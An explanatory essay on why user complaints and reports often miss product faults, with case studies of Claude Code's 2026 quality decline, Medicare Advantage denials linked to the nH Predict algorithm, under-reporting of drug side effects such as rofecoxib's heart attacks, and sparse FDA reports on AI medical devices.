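Reasoning effort is roughly how long the model thinks before it acts. More thinking usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up more of a subscriber's allowance. The first fault arose when Anthropic made medium effort the default, partly because some users had complained that Claude Code thought for so long at high effort that it seemed to have frozen. Users could switch back, but most kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the choice more prominent. The company could have taken this for approval. It restored the higher default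 after more customers said they preferred it.

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. The bug made the tool delete it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing things. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

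Anthropic added the instruction to write less because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. Claude was supposed to keep text between tool calls to at most 25 words, and final answers to at most 100 unless the task needed more.

### Why the tests looked clean

Anthropic's tests did show that lower effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. The company decided that the exchange was worth it, but later called this "the wrong tradeoff".

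The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case, but such sessions were common for some users. Willison (2026), a software developer, had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, a change to how the tool displayed Claude's thinking, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

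Weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. Because users had complained, Anthropic's engineers investigated by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One of these revealed the fault, showing a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Like an absence of complaints, passing tests are evidence against a fault only if the fault would probably have made a test fail. A test that opens a new session and finishes within ten minutes cannot trigger a bug that needs an idle hour, however many times it runs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the tool from the public, so their use could also miss faults in the public versions.

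Outside tests could miss the faults too. In *Issue*, an April 6 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one sceptic pointed to a public tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem, although the lower effort setting and the bug were both in effect that day.

### Why users could report these faults

Many of the people who complained were experts who used Claude Code for much of their working day. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) quotes a research manager at Microsoft and an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. These users' work was also easy to check, since code often fails visibly.

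They also knew how well the tool had worked before. Laurenzo examined 6,852 session logs containing 234,760 tool uses and found that Claude had moved from reading several files before making a change to editing almost straight away. Few users could have made this comparison. Laurenzo wrote on Hacker News that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, so anyone who hadn't changed the setting or made a backup had to rely on memory.

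Finally, complaining was easy because users could type "/feedback" without leaving the tool. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because of users who did this or who posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

Even with these advantages, some users thought the fault might be their own. One commenter had found Claude "extra 'dumb'" for two or three weeks and put it down to changed expectations or poor context. Another searched old logs, found 2.1 times as many expletives per message in the past week as in the three weeks before, and concluded that either the model had degraded or their own patience had.

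Other heavy users had noticed no problem. Several said they broke their work into small, well-specified tasks, and one said his team always told Claude to research and plan first, which would make up for a tendency to edit without reading. These are only forum comments, but they suggest that skilled users can work around a fault without realising it exists, so a company that relied on their complaints would not learn of it.

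### Why the reports were hard to interpret

Anthropic says that the reports were at first "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". A language model can handle the same request well one day and badly the next, so every user has some bad sessions. The three changes also affected different people at different times. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle could have encountered neither of the first two faults in March.

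Other changes added to the confusion. Anthropic had hidden Claude's reasoning from the display, so some users thought it was reasoning less. In late March, the company also tightened usage limits during busy hours. Many users suspected that Anthropic was weakening the model to save computing power, which the company denied.

Some of the evidence users circulated was poor. VentureBeat describes a widely shared claim from April 12 that Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on a hallucination test. The earlier run had 6 tasks and the later one had 30. On the 6 tasks common to both runs, the score had gone from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, which could easily be chance. By April 12, Anthropic had repaired two of the faults and had not yet introduced the third.

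Laurenzo's analysis was much more careful, but Anthropic has not confirmed all of it. Laurenzo dated the decline from February, before the first of the three changes, and attributed it to reduced thinking. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding Claude's reasoning did not affect how much it reasoned. But InfoQ notes that the symptoms in the analysis closely match the faults Anthropic found. Users can be right that a product has got worse even if a company disproves their explanation of when or why.

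Anthropic seems to have been slow to make this distinction. According to Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026), the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency.

But a rise in complaints doesn't always mean there is a large fault. In the autumn of 2025, more users complained publicly that Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, was performing badly. OpenAI's staff had seen no immediate evidence of this in their own use or in the main product figures. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a team investigated full-time and found no single large fault that explained the complaints. It did find several small ones, including a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of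 a sentence, which affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Some users had also adopted habits that made the model less accurate, such as letting conversations run so long that Codex had to summarise them repeatedly. OpenAI's product figures, which had shown no clear problem, were therefore more accurate than Anthropic's had been.

### The faults of August and September 2025

Users had already noticed one decline in Claude's answers before Anthropic's own checks detected it. Three faults in the systems that run Claude caused that decline in the late summer of 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, one put odd characters or broken code into answers, and one made Claude choose worse responses. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing fault affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance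 Issues*.

That fault had started small. Anthropic's public notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from August 5 and says its impact increased from August 29. Anthropic opened the incident only in September, about four weeks after the fault began. Somebody who checked the complaints on August 12, a week after the fault began, might well have found nothing unusual.

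As in 2026, the symptoms varied so much that the reports did not point to one cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* says that internal checks did not catch the problems right away and engineers identified them only after many user reports. Anthropic then promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring. Just over six months later, its tests missed the reasoning bug, so users' reports were still useful.

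### Background complaints and the size of an alarm

The background complaints that any popular product receives also help to explain the delays.

As an illustration, suppose a company receives an average of 400 complaints a day about a coding tool, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 20. Chance alone would produce that spread if complaints were independent, because the standard deviation would then be the square root of the average. To avoid constant false alarms, the company investigates only when a day's total is at least three standard deviations above average, which is 460 complaints, or 60 extra.

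If the detection probability p is 0.003, as in the pharmacy example, 60 extra complaints correspond to 60/0.003, or 20,000 affected sessions, so a fault could spoil about that many sessions in a day without setting off the alarm. If the company normally received no complaints, the earlier formula for silence would give a 95 percent chance of at least one complaint after only 1,000 affected sessions. Programmers who use a tool all day probably complain more readily than pharmacy customers. If p were 0.03, a fault could spoil only about 2,000 sessions in a day without setting off the alarm.

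A company can detect smaller faults by adding up complaints over several days. If a fault adds d complaints a day, the total excess after n days is n·d on average, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to 20√n. The excess reaches three standard deviations when

n·d = 3 × 20√n, so n = (60/d)²

| Extra complaints a day | Affected sessions a day | Days until the excess reaches the alarm | Affected sessions by then |
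|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 16 | 80,000 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 |

Smaller faults take longer to find and spoil more sessions in total before anyone investigates. A week without complaints after an update is therefore reasonable evidence against the faults in the top two rows, but not against those in the bottom two.

The calculation also assumes that the background rate of complaints stays the same. If the number of users grows by 15 percent, complaints should rise from 400 to 460 a day, and the alarm goes off even though there is no fault. Claude Code was growing quickly in the spring of 2026, so a raw count would have been a poor guide. Dividing complaints by sessions corrects for growth, but not for a viral post that prompts thousands of people to complain in one afternoon.

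One solution is to release a change to only some users at first. Growth and viral posts affect users both with and without the change, so a difference between the two groups is more likely to come from the change. Anthropic now plans gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less intelligent.

Sorting complaints by server group also makes faults easier to detect. Suppose the 400 complaints come equally from 100 groups of servers, so that each group accounts for 4 a day with a standard deviation of 2. A fault in one group would then trigger the alarm after only 6 extra complaints, or 2,000 affected sessions. OpenAI tried something similar with Codex. According to Tibo, the company changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware involved, and encouraged people to use it so that there would be enough reports to reveal a fault in any group of machines.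 However, checking each group separately increases the chance of a false alarm, since any of the 100 counts could trigger one each day.

### Faults that the same users could miss

If Anthropic updated Claude Code again and complaints per session stayed level for a month, that would be decent evidence that the update had not made the tool conspicuously forgetful or careless in programmers' everyday tasks. It would be much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks or work that nobody watches. One user whom InfoQ quotes said that drops in quality are obvious when a person is working with Claude, but that in automated pipelines "they're silent until 3 tasks downstream".

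The faults of 2025 and 2026 were losses of quality that wasted users' time and money and tried their patience. Anthropic did not report them as safety harms. The affected users had the feedback command and every reason to use it. Security flaws in the code Claude writes are different, because a flawed program can run normally until someone attacks it, and the people harmed may be the program's customers. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice developers would not catch the flaws that Claude introduced.

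Programmers who compare a new model with older ones are unlikely to notice or complain about a flaw that was about as common before. Nolan reports tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5, both older models.

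## Medicare Advantage denials: harm noticed but seldom appealed

A programmer who notices that a coding tool has gotten worse can report it by typing one command. An elderly patient whose insurer refuses to pay for her rehabilitation is also told directly. She has a legal right to appeal, but about eight in nine of these refusals are not appealed.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide coverage. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it. This can prevent unnecessary care, but an insurer also saves money when it refuses care that a patient needs.

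Some of the most disputed decisions concern care after a hospital stay, such as a few weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Several insurers hand these decisions to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, bought in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a 2019 document that appears to project 16.6 days in a nursing facility for one patient. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

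### How often appeals succeed

In 2024, the latest year with full figures, insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) also collected June 2024 data from 19 insurers on care after hospital stays. The table combines the KFF figures above with those in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

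| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7 percent | 11.5 percent | 80.7 percent |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12 percent | 18 percent | 95 percent |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54 percent | 31 percent | 43 percent |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65 percent | 36 percent | 36 percent |

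KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025, but the data don't include the share of denials appealed. The 67 percent figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the drop from 80.7 percent may not be a real change.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the patient's needs. As KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The insurer may also give in to protect the plan's public quality rating. If it upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts that rating.

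Strategy alone probably doesn't explain why insurers gave in on 95 percent of nursing facility appeals, because the same rule applies to rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where they gave in on fewer than half. But those stays cost more, so insurers have more reason to contest them. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been denied necessary care, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

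### Denials after automation

*Refusal of Recovery* draws on more than 280,000 pages of insurers' internal documents. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, denied 8.7 percent of requests for care after hospital stays in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The denial rate for nursing facilities rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent. 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for the company. Public data alone would not have revealed these increases, because UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all services barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

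The company was automating parts of its review during the same period. Minutes from 2021 record that tests of one model produced "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, denials rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval, which would make the extra denials correct.

The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that software caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the data troubling whether predictive technology or people made the decisions. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide whether to admit patients to facilities, and all three insurers under investigation said only human reviewers could issue final denials. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that the inspector general's later reports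 did not account for wide variations in the cost and quality of this care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*.

The denial rate has remained high. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), one from each party, wrote to UnitedHealthcare that it had denied 12.9 percent of nursing-facility requests in June 2024 and had reversed 99.7 percent of those denials that patients or their doctors appealed.

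### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, who was 91, fell and broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that his estate helped bring against UnitedHealth Group, the insurer paid for 20 days of nursing-facility care in July and then stopped, although his therapists thought he needed more. His family appealed at once and lost.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, knowing that 90 percent of its outputs were wrong. It also alleges that the company kept using it because only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Both figures are unproven allegations, and both have problems.

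The 0.2 percent figure comes from a KFF study of a different market, the insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage is more than fifty times higher. The 90 percent figure appears to rest on the plaintiffs' allegation that appeals reverse over 90 percent of denials. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. Even if the allegation is true, it describes only the denials that people appealed.

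UnitedHealth Group denies both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4. It also argues that the claims fail to the extent that plaintiffs did not complete the appeals process. If the court agrees, people who never appealed could be missing from the lawsuit as well as from the appeals data.

No court has ruled on whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about the algorithm, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The parties were still gathering evidence that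 September, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients.

The appeals figures in the table don't cover cases like Lokken's. They count refusals to authorize care in advance, whereas his insurer ended payment for care he was already receiving. In their letter, the senators ask UnitedHealthcare how many notices it has issued ending payment in this way, and how many patients appealed.

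### Why so few people appeal

Noticing the harm is easier here than in most of the earlier cases. The patient knows that the insurer has refused to cover her care, and the doctor who recommended it can tell her whether the refusal makes medical sense.

She also knows which company refused, but she usually can't tell whether software influenced the decision, like the job applicants in New York who don't know that a tool scored them. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth rarely shows patients their nH Predict reports and rejects requests for them on the grounds that they are proprietary. The company denies this. A patient can appeal without knowing about the software, so an appeal can reveal that a denial was wrongful without showing what caused it.

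The senators also asked UnitedHealthcare for every complaint it had received about algorithms or AI. A very small number would be weak evidence that its software works well, because most patients would have complained about the denial rather than the software.

Most cases are probably lost at the report stage. The patient is ill, often just out of surgery or stroke care, and may need a relative to act for her. The appeals process has up to five levels, from the insurer to a federal council, and KFF calls it complicated and time-consuming. An initial denial delays care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. Going home with a visiting nurse may seem easier than appealing, and most people cannot afford to pay privately, since Medicare's average payment for a nursing-facility stay is $16,000.

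Some patients also don't live long enough to pursue a dispute. Three people who were suing UnitedHealth in their own names in April 2024 had died by September 2026, and their estates had taken over their claims.

### How many denials were wrong?

Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and a doctor has more reason to do the paperwork when the case is strong. Appeals may therefore succeed more often than they would have for the remaining denials, so the 80.7 percent success rate doesn't show that 3.3 million of the 4.1 million denials were wrong.

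For the sake of calculation, call a denial wrongful if an appeal would have overturned it at least in part. Let D be the number of denials, a the share appealed, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrongful. Then

wrongful denials = D × (a·r + (1 − a)·u)

In 2024, patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 denials and got about 380,000 of them overturned. If none of the unappealed denials were wrongful (u = 0), the total number of wrongful denials is about 380,000. If all of them were (u = 1), the total is about 4 million. The gap between these limits is the number of unappealed denials, D × (1 − a), or 3.6 million. A different success rate on appeal would move both limits by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged.

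A more natural way to choose a value between the limits is to ask how much more likely people are to appeal a wrongful denial than a justified one. Among appeals, the odds that a denial was wrongful were 0.807 to 0.193, or about 4.2 to 1. If people were ten times as likely to appeal wrongful denials, the odds among all denials would be a tenth of that, or 0.42 to 1, which means 29 percent of denials would be wrongful.

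| Assumption about 2024 | Wrongful denials | Share of all denials | Share of wrongful denials appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People appealed every wrongful denial | 0.38 million | 9 percent | 100 percent |
| People were ten times as likely to appeal a wrongful denial | 1.2 million | 29 percent | 31 percent |
| People were equally likely to appeal either kind | 3.3 million | 81 percent | 11.5 percent |
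| Every unappealed denial was wrongful | 4.0 million | 98 percent | 9.5 percent |

The last column gives the detection probability p from the earlier calculations, with a successful appeal in place of a recorded complaint. All four rows fit the published totals exactly.

The first and last rows are hard to believe, but it is less clear which of the middle two is right. From 2019 to 2024, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent, while the success rate of appeals stayed above 80 percent. If people had already been appealing the strongest cases, the extra appeals should mostly have been weaker, and the success rate should have fallen noticeably. This suggests that the unappealed denials include many wrongful ones, but the evidence is weak because the kinds of care that insurers denied may also have changed.

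The number of wrongful denials also depends on how "wrongful" is defined. If half of the successful appeals only supplied a missing document, the number of proven misjudgments drops to about 190,000. But some denials that insurers upheld may also have been wrong, as Lokken's family believes his was.

### A low appeal rate as evidence of accuracy

Patients accept nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials, but that doesn't show the denials are accurate. Among three kinds of care after a hospital stay, people appealed nursing-facility denials least often, at 18 percent, compared with 31 percent for rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term hospitals. Yet the nursing-facility appeals succeeded 95 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the others.

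The appeal rate would be good evidence of accuracy only if most people with a wrongful denial appealed. A low rate shows at most that patients did not think an appeal was possible or worth the trouble. The rate could fall because decisions improved or because the appeal form became harder to fill in.

An insurer could deliberately lower the rate without helping most patients. *Refusal of Recovery* describes meetings in late 2022 and early 2023 at which UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision early, which would help patients if the company did so for everyone. The Senate staff suspected that it might do so only for patients likely to appeal. The emails record discussions of such a system but don't show that the company built one.

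If it did, the appeals data could change dramatically. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 requests and patients would appeal 115 of them. If a model predicted those 115 perfectly, the insurer could approve them in advance. Appeals against wrongful denials would fall to zero, but 885 patients would still go without care.

### Reviewing denials that nobody appealed

Independent doctors could estimate u directly by reading a random sample of unappealed denials. Suppose they read 400 files from 2024 and judge 120 of the denials, or 30 percent, to be wrongful. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 25.5 to 34.5 percent. Applying that range to all unappealed denials and adding the 380,000 successful appeals would give a total of 1.3 to 1.6 million wrongful denials. The appeals data alone are consistent with any total from 0.4 to 4 million.

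The reviewers would need both the file the insurer had at the time and the patient's full medical record. A denial that looks wrong only given the full record suggests missing paperwork, while one that also looks wrong given the insurer's file suggests bad judgment by the insurer. The reviewers should also not know what the insurer decided, since they might defer to it.

According to the senators' letter, an earlier inspector general review of individual cases found that insurers had denied post-hospital care that traditional Medicare would have covered. The office now plans an in-depth review of a sample of case files, according to TechTarget. To learn about the majority of patients, who don't appeal, it will have to include denials that nobody appealed. To learn about nH Predict, it will also need to know which decisions involved the algorithm and what the algorithm recommended, because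 patients could not have reported this themselves.

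## Drugs and AI medical devices: harm blamed on something else

A Medicare patient whose insurer won't pay for a nursing facility knows which company refused, but a man who has a heart attack while taking a painkiller may not suspect the drug, because men his age often have heart attacks. Drug regulators depend on patients and doctors to suspect the drug and report it, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often they do.

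### How many side effects go unreported

Many countries let doctors, and often patients, report suspected harm from a drug to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects among a group of patients. In the median study, 94 percent of those side effects had never reached a reporting system.

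The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. Where the true rate falls in that range makes a great difference when estimating harm from reports. 100 reports represent about 560 cases if 82 percent of side effects go unreported, and 5,000 if 98 percent do.

Side effects often went unreported even when they were serious. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95 percent for all side effects and 80 percent for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was still 95 percent for serious ones.

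Figures for particular kinds of reaction vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare and often fatal reaction in which the skin comes off in sheets. Only 4 percent of 674 episodes reached the national reporting program. Staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions to drugs. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports with hospital records for 20 kinds of reaction. Depending on the reaction, the number of reports was between 0 and 130 percent of the number in the hospital records, which evidently missed some cases too.

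The main result of the 2006 review has held up reasonably well. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a 2026 study, still puts under-reporting of serious reactions above 90 percent. Other recent reviews have focused on the reasons for under-reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found under-reporting to be strongly related to what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

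An AI company can't apply the 94 percent directly to its own product, because the figure varies so much between hospitals and between reactions. Researchers in a study of this kind can count a side effect only if they recognise it as one. If they and the patient's doctor both put a heart attack down to age, it appears in neither the study's count of side effects nor the count of reports. The 94 percent therefore mainly measures failures to report, and harm that everybody blames on something else is additional.

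### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. More than 80 million people took it between 1999 and September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Many of the people who took Vioxx were at an age when heart attacks are common. David Graham, a drug-safety official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a 2005 hearing that a man aged 65 to 74 had a one-in-50 chance of a heart attack that year, according to HealthDay (2005). A doctor whose patient had a heart attack could already explain it by age, smoking or blood pressure. Berman (2021) likewise says that it is less obvious to ask whether a drug caused something as common as a heart attack than to recognise a rare event.

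Trials with comparison groups revealed the danger, though the first trial's results had another possible explanation. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* describes VIGOR, a trial that Merck submitted to the FDA in June 2000. In it, 0.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, another painkiller. Either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and the initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

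The APPROVe trial tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It compared the drug with a placebo, which could not protect anyone from heart attacks. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* reports that 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years. If the drug had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time.

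An outside committee had confirmed each event without knowing which treatment the patient was taking. Nobody had to make the impossible judgment of whether rofecoxib had caused a particular heart attack.

Graham later estimated that rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or strokes in 88,000 to 139,000 Americans, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2005), an advocacy group.

Some doctors did suspect the drug. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of the reports about rofecoxib from 1999 onwards. But when millions of older people take a drug, some will have heart attacks whether or not it is dangerous, and reports alone don't show whether heart attacks were more common than usual. Between the publication of the VIGOR results and the new label, the number of reports from physicians stayed constant, while the number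 from lawyers grew substantially.

### Common harms are harder to attribute

Suppose a drug gives some illness to 1 in every 1,000 users each year, in addition to those who would have had it anyway. The share of cases among users that are due to the drug is

share due to the drug = e / (e + b)

where e is the extra risk and b is the ordinary risk. The table shows what happens in a million users if the extra risk is always the same and only the ordinary risk changes.

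| Ordinary cases a year | Cases a year with the drug | Share due to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 1,100 | 91 percent |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50 percent |
| 20,000 | 21,000 | 5 percent |

The drug harms 1,000 people in every row. In the top row, a doctor who blames the drug for a case will almost always be right. In the bottom row, which uses Graham's figure for heart attacks in older men, a doctor who blames the drug will be wrong 19 times out of 20, so she could reasonably look for another cause first. For a given amount of added harm, the attribution probability falls as the harm becomes more common without the drug.

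A common problem such as a rash is still easy to attribute to a drug if it appears an hour after the first pill and returns with the second. A heart attack after months of treatment has no such timing to link it to the drug.

A doctor could look for an excess of heart attacks among her own patients instead of judging cases one at a time. Suppose she prescribes a painkiller to 50 men aged 65 to 74. She should expect one heart attack among them in a year if the drug is harmless, and two if it doubles the risk. But about 26 percent of doctors with 50 such patients would see at least two even if the drug were harmless. Four or more would be surprising, because only about 2 percent of doctors would see that many with a harmless drug. The drug would have to multiply the risk by about 3.7 for half of these doctors to see four or more. If it only doubled the risk, as rofecoxib roughly did in APPROVe,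 about 14 percent would see that many, and they would have to keep count to notice.

Even a single case of toxic epidermal necrolysis is surprising, and doctors know that drugs often cause it. Suppose a new drug causes 100 cases, and doctors report only 4 percent of them, as in Canada. The regulator should still receive about four reports, and the chance of receiving none is exp(−4), or about 2 percent. The regulator would find it hard to ignore four reports of such a rare illness, all naming the same new drug, but would learn very little from four reports of heart attacks.

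### Reports about AI medical devices

A program that helps radiologists find tumours has much the same problem as rofecoxib. Radiologists sometimes miss tumours without any software, so a missed tumour doesn't show that the program is at fault. The patient may learn of it a year later, when she and her doctor can blame a fast-growing cancer or a tired radiologist.

The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, including deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports about 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

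Two products accounted for 594 of these reports, or 63 percent: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that people use at home with a phone app. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports, but the top four product types in their breakdown account for only 82 percent. Either way, most types of AI device have few reports or none. Babic and colleagues caution that the two leading products aren't necessarily worse than the others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

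None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32 percent lacked its date, and 30 percent lacked the reporter's occupation. Dates and occupations were missing more often than in reports about medical devices in general.

Even a complete report can mislead. The only two reports labelled as deaths concern users of the glucose monitor, and nobody linked either death to the device. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after its heart-scan software appeared to have missed a patient's disease. Its investigation then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

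The form suits a cracked hip implant better than a faulty prediction, because it records what went wrong for one patient. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. That isn't a malfunction, since an 80 percent chance leaves a 20 percent chance that she doesn't have the disease. But if the program gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients, and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. Someone has to compare all 100 results to see this, and no individual patient or doctor has anything to report. The same is true of a program that works less well for one ethnic group, or one that becomes less accurate as the hospital's patients change.

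Doctors can also start ignoring a program they find useless. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody would ordinarily think to report this.

The number of reports has grown since. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, about 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may still involve the AI, because a surgeon can see that an instrument was in the wrong place without knowing which part of the navigation system was at fault.

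Reuters reports that TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, had drawn reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before its makers added AI in 2021. After that, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and harm. The company that now owns TruDi says the reports show only that surgeons were using the device when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the device or its AI to any injury. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the AI caused harm, because the number of operations may also have grown and the reports don't separate the AI from the rest of the device.

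### What zero reports can show

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found no MAUDE report and no European safety notice for 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 826 with no report or notice.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for silence, if we treat a recall as the sign of a serious fault. Of the recalled devices, 22 out of 43 (51 percent) had no reports or notices, compared with 804 out of 860 (93 percent) of the others. The ratio is 0.51/0.93, or about 0.55. A device chosen at random had a 4.8 percent chance of having been recalled, and one with no reports or notices had a 2.7 percent chance, so silence was weak evidence of safety.

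It is probably even weaker for other faults. A manufacturer can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has discovered, and an undiscovered fault is unlikely to produce a report either.

*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a post by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists ten types of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 devices, with no reports or recalls. Babic and colleagues found two reports for one of the ten types, so the count may be slightly off. Most of these programs analyse medical images. Hardian Health doubts that the programs go unused in hospitals or never make mistakes, and concludes that users and manufacturers aren't reporting the mistakes.

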